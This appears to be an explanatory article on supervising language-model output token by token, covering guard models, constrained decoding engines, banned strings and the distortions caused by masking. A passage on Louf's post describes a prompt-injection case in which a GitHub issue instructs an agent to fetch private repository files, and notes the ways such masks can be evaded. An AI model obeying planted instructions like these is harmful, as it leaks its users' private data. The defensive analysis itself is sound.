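# Supervising a language model token by token with a second model

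## How text is generated, and where a second model can intervene

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To produce an answer, a program runs the network, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the network only computes the probabilities, a second model can help pick each token. It can also read the text as it grows and interrupt it.

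The generator is the model whose output is supervised. The companion model is the second model, which scores, filters or monitors the generator's tokens as they are produced. It can be anything from a full language model to a classifier with a few thousand parameters.

### The generation loop

Each round starts from the prefix, meaning the user's prompt plus every token generated so far. The network turns the prefix into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. A final linear layer, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, maps the hidden state at the last position to one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so the program converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

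$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the programmer sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution.

Take the prefix "Mix the bleach with", a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and invented logits of 2, 1 and 0:

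| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| vinegar | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| soap | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. As $T$ approaches zero the top token takes everything, which is greedy decoding. At $T = 1$ the program uses the generator's probabilities as they stand. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and starts the next round, until the draw yields a special end token or the text hits a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities along the way:

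$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can get stuck repeating itself, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of generation algorithms, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*. Plain sampling occasionally draws a very unlikely token, and the text loses coherence. Common compromises are top-k sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some chosen total. Both set the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. Editing the distribution before the draw is therefore routine and doesn't require a second model.

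Editing the generator's next-token probabilities requires access to them. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial providers were increasingly withholding these probabilities for practical and security reasons. Customers who send prompts to someone else's server often can't edit them, though anyone who runs the generator on their own machines still can do so freely.

### The cache that makes each step cheap

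Read literally, the loop looks wasteful, since it sends the whole prefix through the network again for each new token. In practice it doesn't. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token's representation draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The output of attention at position $t$ is a weighted sum of the values so far,

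$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

and the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ come from comparing the current query with all the keys up to $t$. Only the newest query enters this expression, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, while the keys and values of the earlier tokens are the same ones the network computed in earlier rounds. The program therefore stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache. It processes the prompt once, in parallel (the prefill stage), and afterwards computes vectors for one new token per round (the decode stage).

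This cuts the attention work in each round from quadratic in the length of the text to linear, but the cache takes up memory. For OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, *Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a cache of about 1 GB for a single text of 2,048 tokens, or about half a megabyte per token. At 100,000 tokens, the cache of a similar-sized model, CodeLlama-7B, takes 50 GB, compared with 14 GB for the model's weights, according to *PackKV* (2025).

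Because of the cache, some interventions require much less recomputation than others. Changing the odds of the next token leaves the cache intact, since that token has not been added to the prefix yet. Deleting the last sentence discards only that sentence's entries. Changing a word near the beginning would invalidate every entry after it, which is one reason to catch problems early. If the second model is also a transformer, it has to process the text and keep its own cache, which adds to the compute and memory required.

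### Four places to intervene

Back to the bleach. Mixing it with vinegar releases chlorine gas, so a companion model might reasonably lean against that continuation.

The companion could reweight the tokens. Suppose it estimates that the finished text will be safe with probability 0.9 if the next token is "water", 0.1 if it is "vinegar" and 0.8 if it is "soap". Multiplying the generator's probabilities (at $T = 1$) by these numbers and rescaling gives 86.1%, 3.5% and 10.4%. "Vinegar" is still possible, but one-seventh as likely as before. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses this method. Its predictor reads a partial text, estimates whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality, and adjusts the generator's probabilities accordingly. It needs only the logits from the generator.

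The companion could instead block tokens outright. With a threshold of 0.5, the probability of "vinegar" drops to zero and the other two tokens rescale to 88.1% and 11.9%. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. Structured-output decoding uses the same masking to enforce a formal grammar, without a companion.

The third option is to leave the odds unchanged and stop the text. If the generator writes "Mix the bleach with vinegar", the companion flags it and the program ends the answer there. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a companion built for this, a streaming guard that classifies the response token by token as it arrives.

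Finally, the program can go back and delete an offending sentence, then have the generator produce another. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this claim by claim, where a claim is roughly a sentence or line. A guard model scores the risk of each completed claim. If the risk is too high, the program discards the claim and samples a new one from the point where the discarded claim began.

Whether "vinegar" is a bad token in the example depends on what comes after it, which hasn't been generated yet. "Mix the bleach with vinegar and you will make chlorine gas" starts with the same five words and is a good warning. The scores above were therefore estimates of the probability that the text completed from a given prefix will satisfy the rule, which the literature calls the value function. Reweighting and forbidding both need this estimate before the token is fixed. A guard that stops the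 text or sends the generator back can wait for a few more words and guess less, but if the program shows tokens as they appear, someone may already have read them.

Speculative decoding, a common technique, uses a second model to speed up generation rather than supervise it. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large one checks them in parallel, accepting some and rejecting others. The acceptance rule preserves the large model's output distribution, so the small model affects how fast the text appears but not what it is likely to contain.

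### How large a companion has to be

The largest second models are full language models that read the text and write out a verdict in words. Dedicated guard models are smaller. The Qwen Team released theirs with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The streaming version is a language model with an extra classification layer that labels each token position. The added part can be as small as a single linear layer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes one that turns the hidden state at each position into a risk score.

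If the hidden state belongs to the generator itself, that small layer is a probe. A probe reads activations that the generator has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It only works for an operator with access to the generator's internals, whereas a separate guard needs only the text.

### Training the generator, or checking the finished answer

The usual way to change what a language model writes is to train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the generator's weights so that answers people prefer become more likely. Training of this sort and token-level reweighting can aim at the very same thing, which Welleck and colleagues write as

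$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

where $p$ is the original generator, $r$ is a reward for the whole answer, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the reward pull harder. Training moves the weights until ordinary sampling comes out near $q^*$. Reweighting leaves the weights as they are and tries to approximate $q^*$ one token at a time.

The case for the second route is mostly practical. Einbinder and colleagues note that fine-tuning is expensive, can erode a model's general abilities, and must be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes. A companion can be swapped in an afternoon, at least in principle. Kang and colleagues add that trained models remain open to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around the training. That is a fair argument for another layer of defence, but it doesn't show that a companion is harder to fool. A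 companion also typically needs training, and it adds computation to every token, which a fine-tuned generator does not.

The other familiar arrangement is to let the generator finish and then have a classifier check the answer. This is simple and has the advantage that the classifier sees the whole answer, so it can recognize the chlorine warning as a warning. The Qwen Team reports a modest loss of accuracy when its guard judges unfinished text instead of complete responses.

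Checking an answer only once it is complete is too late for a user who has been watching the words arrive. Einbinder and colleagues point out that such a check can only block an answer, so it gives no indication of what the generator should have written. The program could keep generating new answers until one passes. If the generator produces an acceptable answer one time in fifty, that takes fifty full drafts on average, and if it never produces one, the program never finishes. Token-level intervention tries to avoid this waste by acting on a bad continuation before the rest of the draft is generated.

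### One model choosing another's tokens

*An explanation for every token*, a 2023 forum post, proposed having a second language model choose each token and explain every choice. It used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the generator and GPT-4 as the companion. The author would have preferred a generator stronger than the companion, but GPT-4 was the only model available to the author that could follow the instructions reliably, and OpenAI's interface did not expose GPT-4's probabilities.

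The demonstration starts with the question "What is the capital of France?" The program requested text-davinci-003's five most likely next tokens, the maximum the interface would return. These were "The" with a leading space (99.373%), "Paris" (0.443%), "The" without the space (0.127%), a bare space, and a line break. The program put all five into a prompt for GPT-4, each with its probability and the text as it would look with that token added. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis and picked "Paris", which text-davinci-003 had rated more than 200 times less likely than its first choice. The program appended "Paris" and began the next round.

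GPT-4's stated reason was that an assistant wouldn't begin this answer with "The". That is wrong, since "The capital of France is Paris" is a fine answer and almost certainly what text-davinci-003 would have written. But the explanation did match the choice, and the author found no case in which GPT-4's reasoning supported one token but it selected another. The author saw this consistency as the method's main attraction, because the reasoning a language model writes before an ordinary answer sometimes has no bearing on the answer. The evidence is a handful of demonstrations, and the author didn't claim a rigorous test.

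Two additions let GPT-4 end the text early if the answer had gone wrong and propose a token of its own. The program added the proposed token to the list with an arbitrary probability of 75%, then had a fresh instance of GPT-4 choose from the list. In a game of tic-tac-toe, GPT-4's proposed token avoided an invalid board position that text-davinci-003 missed. In a piece of Python code, however, GPT-4 passed over the generator's correct "return" and put an unrecoverable error into the last line. GPT-4 could not delete earlier tokens, and its instructions told it to halt if that was the only remedy.

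The author called the method brittle and reported that the output was often worse than either model would have produced alone, with generation 100 to 1,000 times slower and correspondingly more expensive. Much of the slowdown comes from asking for a written explanation at every token, whereas Yang and Klein's predictor, two years earlier, returned only numbers. The author hoped that a weaker but trusted model might one day make safe use of a powerful, untrusted generator, which would have little room to manipulate its supervisor through single-token suggestions.

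## How structured-output decoding forbids tokens

Having GPT-4 judge every token was slow and unreliable, but an ordinary parser can check some rules quickly and without error, such as whether a text is valid JSON. Programs commonly exchange data in JSON, a format in which curly braces enclose named fields, each with a value. A JSON schema lists the fields an object must have and the values each may take. Constrained decoding runs such a parser inside the generation loop to remove every token that would break the format. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic both offer constrained decoding in their commercial interfaces. Customers who can't edit the probabilities themselves can therefore send a schema and have the provider do the masking.

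### A JSON object, token by token

Before generation starts, an engine compiles the schema into an automaton. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) defines a finite-state automaton as a set of input symbols, a finite set of states, some initial and final states, and a set of edges. Each edge leads from one state to another and carries a symbol. The automaton reads a text by following the edges that match its characters, and accepts the text if it ends in a final state. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in tools such as grep, describe exactly the sets of texts that finite-state automata can accept.

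During generation, as Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev set out in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), a checker first advances its state by the latest token. It then computes a mask $m$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary: 1 if the output could still become valid after that token, and 0 if it couldn't. The program runs the generator, removes the tokens marked 0, rescales the others and draws from

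$$q(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{prefix})\, m(v)}{\sum_u p(u \mid \text{prefix})\, m(u)}$$

In code, this usually means setting the forbidden logits to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with vinegar, and the schema requires an object with a single field, "safe", whose value is true or false. If the schema allows no spaces, only two outputs are valid, `{"safe":true}` and `{"safe":false}`. With a toy vocabulary of twelve tokens (`{`, `{"`, `"`, `safe`, `:`, `":`, `true`, `false`, `}`, `Yes`, `No` and an end token), one run might go like this:

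| Output so far | Tokens left after masking | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `safe` | `safe` |
| `{"safe` | `"` and `":` | `":` |
| `{"safe":` | `true` and `false` | `false` |
| `{"safe":false` | `}` | `}` |
| `{"safe":false}` | end token | end token |

Suppose the generator favors a plain-text answer and starts with 91% on `No`, 6% on `{"` and 3% on `{`. Masking removes `No` and rescales the other two to 67% and 33%. Only the fourth round affects the content of the answer. If the generator has 60% on `false`, 20% on `true` and the rest on forbidden tokens in that round, the program draws `false` three times out of four. Otherwise it draws `true` and returns a valid object that wrongly states that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix.

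The mask has to account for more than the next character. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining generated code, calls a text completable if some continuation of it satisfies the rule. Constrained decoding keeps the output completable at every step. *ChopChop* also defines two properties that an engine should have: soundness, meaning that everything it produces satisfies the rule, and completeness, meaning that every text that satisfies the rule has some chance of appearing.

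A finite automaton is enough for the "safe" object because the object has a fixed depth. But JSON objects can be nested without limit, and a machine with finitely many states can't count arbitrarily many open braces. Engines therefore also accept context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. To follow such a grammar, they use either a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack that records what is still open, or an Earley parser, which keeps a list of all the grammar rules that the text so far could be partway through.

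Automata can get large even without nesting. A regular expression translates into a nondeterministic automaton of roughly the same size, which can be in several states at once. The deterministic version is always in exactly one state and is simpler to run, but it can need exponentially many states, as *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) points out.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

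Grammar writers think in symbols such as a brace, a quotation mark or a number, but token boundaries don't always match symbol boundaries. A tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) merges characters that often occur together, so `{"` is a single token in the example although it contains a whole brace and the beginning of a string. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call such tokens bridge tokens.

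An engine is easier to write if it permits only tokens that fit within the next grammar symbol. In the example, this would forbid `{"` and force the generator to write `{` and then `"`. The text is the same, so the engine is still sound and complete in *ChopChop*'s sense, but the generator has to produce it from an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show that this can distort the output. When they asked a generator to describe a person in JSON, its most likely next token was a space followed by a quotation mark. With that token forbidden, it produced a tab instead, then kept putting tabs around its colons and commas.

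This is legal JSON, but it lowers accuracy. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, the open model Mistral 7B scored 41.5% when it wrote its answers in JSON without a mask and 30.8% under the naive mask. The score fell to 10% with one more step of lookahead across symbols, and was 41.8% with unlimited lookahead. Only unlimited lookahead allows every token that could lead to a valid output. The researchers call this property minimally invasive, meaning that the engine never intervenes when the generator would have written valid output anyway. With Llama-2 13B, another open model, they traced part of the loss in accuracy to missing bridge tokens, such as a closing brace followed by a comma. Without these tokens, the model could not produce a list of more than one object.

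Templates have a similar problem. Since the field names are known in advance, a library such as Guidance can save time by pasting them in without running the generator. But the library may split the pasted text into different tokens than the generator would. With Guidance templates, Mistral 7B's score fell to 34.5%, and Llama-2 13B's fell from 26.2% to 15.2%.

### Computing the mask quickly

*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compares seven tokenizer families with vocabularies of about 32,000 to 262,000 tokens. Checking every token in a vocabulary that large with a parser at each step can take longer than running the generator. Fast engines do most of this checking in advance or avoid it.

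Outlines, an open-source library, precomputes which vocabulary tokens are legal in each state of a regular expression's automaton, so finding the mask during generation is mostly a lookup. Precomputing is harder for a context-free grammar because the legal tokens can also depend on the parser's stack.

Before generation, DOMINO, the engine that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built, runs every token through a character-level automaton and records which grammar symbols the token would complete or begin. It stores the results as one tree per automaton state. During generation, a parser walks down the tree for the current state and cuts off branches that the grammar doesn't allow at that point. The tree is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the walk is quick. The preparation took between one and five seconds for most of the grammars tested and about twenty seconds for the C grammar.

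DOMINO can make generation faster than decoding without a mask. Much of a JSON object is predictable from the schema, so the engine predicts several tokens ahead from simple counts and has the generator check them together. With a fixed schema, Mistral 7B ran 1.77 times as fast as it did unconstrained. For C code, which is harder to predict, it ran at 0.78 times the unconstrained speed.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) divides the vocabulary differently, by whether the stack is needed to decide if a token is legal. Inside a JSON string, `cat` is legal whatever surrounds the string, but `"}` closes both the string and an object, so it is legal only if an object can end there. XGrammar checks tokens like `cat` in advance and consults the stack during generation only for the rest. Dong and colleagues report speedups of up to 100 times over earlier engines.

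Preparing everything in advance works if the grammar is already known. With agents, programs in which a language model calls software tools, it often isn't, because each request can come with its own tools and each tool with its own schema. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests with 500 tools each, drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar could be reused across requests, but 95.6% of the component parts could. XGrammar-2 therefore caches the parts. It also postpones much of the preparation until generation reaches the state that needs it. The generator can write free text until a tag marks the start of a tool call, when XGrammar-2 applies the mask for that tool.

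XGrammar-2 compiled a grammar in about 10 milliseconds on a single processor thread with tool-calling data, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000 milliseconds. llguidance, an engine built around an Earley parser, added about 250 microseconds per token with OpenAI's Harmony response format and more than 1,000 with Llama's tool-calling format. Complete tool-calling requests took at most 6% longer with XGrammar-2 than without constraints. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B and 128 requests at a time, throughput was 1,938 tokens per second with XGrammar-2 and 738 with the original XGrammar.

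The developers measured the effect of their own optimizations on JSONSchemaBench, a collection of about 11,000 schemas. Average preparation time fell from almost five seconds to 5 milliseconds, but the time to compute each mask rose from 46 to 126 microseconds.

The engines also differed in coverage. With the serving software Li and colleagues used, the version of Outlines they tested couldn't handle tool calling with changing schemas. llguidance could, but it produced empty outputs with one small model and made Llama-3.1-8B drift out of English. A competitor ran these tests, and the fault may lie in how the serving software connects to the engine.

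A simpler method works when the output must come from a fixed list, such as the product codes in a catalogue. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* describes storing the list as a tree in which entries that start with the same characters share a branch. After three or four characters, only 10 to 100 tokens are still allowed, so the engine lists those directly instead of testing every token in the vocabulary.

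### Strings that must never appear

An operator can also give an engine strings that the output must not contain. To ban "bleach", the automaton tracks how many of the word's first letters the output currently ends with. After "ble" the count is three. The token "ach" would bring it to six, so the engine masks it, while "nd" would reset the count to zero and is allowed. Banning only the vocabulary's single token for "bleach" would still let the generator spell the word with smaller tokens. For a long list of banned strings, an Aho–Corasick automaton tracks all of them in one pass. XGrammar-2 also uses one to detect tool tags in free text.

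Banning a string never leads to a dead end, because any output that doesn't yet contain the string would be valid if it stopped there. But if "bleach" is banned and the generator has already written "ble", it has to turn the fragment into another word or misspell "bleach".

Banning a word is harder than banning a string because a word can appear in several forms. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which measures how strongly a model tends to produce a forbidden word, has to count the word in lowercase, uppercase and capitalized forms, each with and without a leading space. It also has to check that the word ends there, so that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), translation systems under such bans often produced a different inflection of the forbidden word. Training the systems on word stems helped somewhat, but the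 problem persisted in many cases.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of ban on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using five related ones. On 194 Italian cards, a description counted as valid if it avoided the target word, the forbidden words, and any word with the same stem as a forbidden one. One method masked every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden stem, which also blocked allowed words that begin the same way. The other method compared the stem of each completed word with the forbidden list. If it matched, the method went back to the start of the word and masked the token that had led to the match.

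| Share of valid descriptions | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Stems masked throughout | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Words checked on completion | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Masking worked better than prompting for the two weaker setups, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning on did better when it was simply told the rules. Almost all the failures under masking were descriptions that contained the target word. The prompt hadn't said that word was forbidden, and the mask couldn't block it because it wasn't on the list of banned stems. Masking did no obvious harm to the descriptions. When Gemma 3 4B tried to guess the target from its own descriptions, the right answer was among its ten most likely tokens 17.0% of the time with the word-by-word check and 11.3% with prompting. Candussio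 and colleagues suggest that the mask pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases, while prompting made its descriptions overcautious and less informative.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) lists invented personal data and profanity among the errors that patterns or substring searches may detect. A pattern can match sixteen digits laid out like a card number, but the match doesn't show whether the number belongs to anyone.

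### Masks from a program analyser

Grammars also miss many errors in program code. Suppose the generator has written `order.` in a program where an order has two fields, `total` and `date`. The language's grammar allows any name after the dot, including `price`, which doesn't exist. A static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, can look up the type of `order` and return the two real names. Monitor-guided decoding turns these names into a mask that removes every token that can't begin or continue `total` or `date`. Code editors use the same kind of analysis to suggest completions.

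*ChopChop* covers grammars and rules of this sort with one algorithm, which requires only a monitor that can decide whether the code so far can be completed. That decision can be difficult, because it means working out whether any continuation of a partial program would pass the type checker. The rules are "semantic" only in a programmer's sense, since they concern types and which names exist. A program that mistakenly reads `order.date` instead of `order.total` can still pass if the types agree.

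*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that in constrained decoding, the source of the rule for which tokens are legal depends on the application. The decoding loop needs only a component that marks each candidate token as legal or illegal.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

Masking guarantees an output's form only if the output finishes. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' arithmetic tests, only 96.8% of Mistral 7B's outputs and 92.0% of Llama-2 13B's were well formed under DOMINO, because some reached the maximum length before the last brace.

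In *The control layer for AI*, Louf argues that masking tokens makes a forbidden output impossible, while checking outputs afterwards and retrying only makes it unlikely. Louf co-wrote Outlines and writes for .txt, a company that sells a constrained-decoding engine. If a company doesn't want its assistant to approve refunds over $500, for example, it can compile that limit into the decoder, so that the amount field only accepts values from 0 to 500.

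When the mask caps refunds at $500, no prompt can make the generator write 501 in the amount field, because the mask doesn't depend on the prompt. A classifier can't guarantee this. But the mask allows a $500 refund to somebody who never bought anything, just as it allows a deserved one. It also allows two $400 refunds to the same customer, unless the engine tracks the total across calls.

In Louf's main example, an agent reads a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and hidden instructions in the issue tell it to fetch files from a private repository. The attack fails because the tool for reading private repositories isn't on the permitted list, so the agent can't write the call. This is a good reason to keep the list short. But a programmer who wants help with private code has to permit that tool, and then a malicious call has the same form as a legitimate one. Similarly,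 an agent limited to approved web addresses could still send a stolen password to one of them if a field in the request accepts arbitrary text.

The post also describes stricter masks that track where each value came from. An agent could only open a file that an earlier search had returned, and could only commit a code change whose tests had passed. These rules would prevent real mistakes, such as invented file names, but would still allow a change containing a back door that the tests don't check for. Louf gives no measurements of how .txt's system performs against attacks.

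Structured-output decoding can therefore rule out actions that a schema can list or a program can check, but it can't enforce rules about meaning. Louf partly concedes this at the outset, observing that a correctly structured object can still describe an illegal discount. Any free-text field can likewise contain a lie or a threat, even when its format is valid. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) raises the further concern that someone could misuse the technique to generate malicious tool calls or database queries with valid syntax.

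### What strict formats do to the answers

A format can also make answers worse. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier reports of losses between 10 and 30% under hard format constraints, and tested whether the mask or the mere mention of a format caused them. They gave six open models problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, under three conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt that described the JSON schema, and the same schema prompt with XGrammar's mask applied. The last column below shows their remedy, in which the model writes a draft first.

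| Model | Plain prompt | Schema in prompt | Schema and mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. Adding the mask lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6 points, and larger models were also affected. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the generator gives to valid tokens at the start of an answer. It would tend to begin with a sentence, but the mask forces a brace. The forced tokens lead it into text it would hardly ever have written, where its probabilities for the next tokens are distorted.

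A simpler reason may also be that the model has to give its answer in the first few tokens, before it can write out the steps. In one of their examples, the problem is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has room only for a final answer. The constrained model wrote 27, which is the result of the first step, dividing 81 by 3. The correct answer is 14. Having no room for the steps would hurt the model even if the mask didn't distort its probabilities, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

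Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' arithmetic test gives similar evidence. They found no loss of accuracy under a minimally invasive mask, but they compared it with unmasked answers that were also in JSON, and their prompts included five worked examples in the required format. With those examples in the prompt, the generator is likely to write valid JSON anyway, so the mask seldom changes its output.

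The remedy is draft-conditioned constrained decoding, in which the model first writes an ordinary answer with no mask. The program adds this draft to the prompt and has the model generate again, this time with the mask. Because the draft already contains the reasoning, the model mostly has to copy the result into the required format. On GSM8K, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1B model, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for the 14B model. Across six models and four benchmarks, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

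Compared with its unmasked answers, the 1B model had lost 18.6 points on MATH500, and the draft recovered 13.8 of them. The 14B model had lost 28.4 points, and the draft recovered only 11.0. It isn't obvious why the larger model recovers so little, since its draft should usually contain the right answer. All six models date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to much stronger ones.

Drafting also means generating two texts, although a smaller model can do the formatting. On GSM8K, a 7B model that drafted and a 1.5B model that formatted scored about 91% together, against 86% for the 14B model under a mask alone. Using the extra computation for repeated masked attempts works less well. Averaged over the models, a majority vote over thirteen masked answers reached 73% on GSM8K, while a single draft followed by a masked answer reached 78%.

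A mask may be necessary when the format has little in common with ordinary prose. On FOLIO, which requires translations into formal logic, prompting alone produced output that was both correct and valid at most 1% of the time for every model. With masking alone, the rate was between 15 and 23%.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the generator to suit the grammar. In the paper's example, a model is about to call something a "great" or "huge" success, but the grammar permits neither word. The most likely permitted token is "real", and the model then continues with "disaster", which is grammatical but the opposite of what it was going to write. The training method, which needs no labelled answers, generates several valid outputs for each input and rewards those that are likely under the original model and from which that model could reconstruct the input. On three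 tasks, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it improved on greedy masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points, without a draft or other extra computation at generation time.

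## Why forbidding tokens one at a time distorts the result

A mask can also distort the program code a generator writes, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *AdapTrack*. In their example, a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. After `torch.`, the generator assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, an older function that this version no longer has. It assigns 19.21% to the current function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but raises a matrix to a power. With `matrix_rank` ruled out, the generator should strongly favor the current function, but under a mask it writes `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and `linalg.matrix_rank` only 20.12%.

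The generator gives the token `matrix` a probability of 60.46%, and the mask allows it because several existing functions begin that way. After `matrix_`, the generator gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removes it. Rescaling then raises the combined probability of the other tokens from 0.41% to 100%. Most of that goes to `power`, and it is too late to switch to `linalg` because the output already begins with `matrix_`.

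### Rescaling once or at every token

Suppose an operator let the generator write freely and threw away every invalid text. The valid texts $L$ would then appear with probability

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. All valid texts have the same denominator, so if the generator rates one of them twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely. This is global renormalization, and $p^*$ is what people usually have in mind when they ask for the generator's answer in a given format.

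Masking renormalizes locally, once per token. Write $Z_t(y)$ for the total probability that the generator gives to legal tokens at position $t$ of the text $y$. Masking produces $y$ with probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

This denominator varies from text to text. It is small for texts that pass through a point where the generator assigned nearly all its probability to forbidden tokens, and dividing by a small number makes those texts more likely. After `matrix_`, the legal tokens have a total probability of 0.41%, so the division at that one step makes `matrix_power` more than 200 times as likely.

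*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case. A generator writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

| Output | No rule | Valid strings only ($p^*$) | Masking ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
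| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both first bits are legal, so the mask leaves each with probability one half. After a 0, only another 0 is legal at each of the four remaining positions, so the output is certain to be 00000. After a 1, every continuation is legal, so the other half of the probability is spread over 16 strings. Masking therefore produces 00000 eight and a half times too often, although the generator gives it the same probability as every other legal string.

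### Deriving the right odds

The correct probability for the next token comes from Bayes' rule. Let $V(\text{prefix})$ be the value function, here the probability that the generator, writing without a mask, turns the prefix into a valid text. Then

$$p^*(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; V(\text{prefix} + v)}{V(\text{prefix})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate $v$, so the correct probability of $v$ is proportional to the generator's probability of $v$ times the value of the prefix with $v$ added.

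Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a text shows that it gives the global target. The value in each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step, leaving $p(y \mid x)\,V(y)/V(x)$. A finished text has value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and $V(x)$ is the total probability of all valid texts, so the result is exactly $p^*(y \mid x)$.

In the five-bit example, the value is 1/16 after a first 0, since the other four bits must all be 0, and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying each by one half and rescaling gives 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1. From the second bit on, masking already gives the right odds.

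This kind of reweighting is called a Doob transform, and it conditions a random process on a later event. A mask is a crude version that replaces every value above 0 with 1. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking gives the right odds at a prefix exactly when all the legal tokens there have equal values.

These values depend on the generator as well as the rule, so counting valid continuations isn't enough to find them. In one of their examples, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba", and the generator starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40%. Each start has just one valid ending, but the generator stops after "a" with probability 0.1 and adds the required "a" after "b" with probability 0.01. Masking starts with "b" 40% of the time, but the correct figure is 6.25%.

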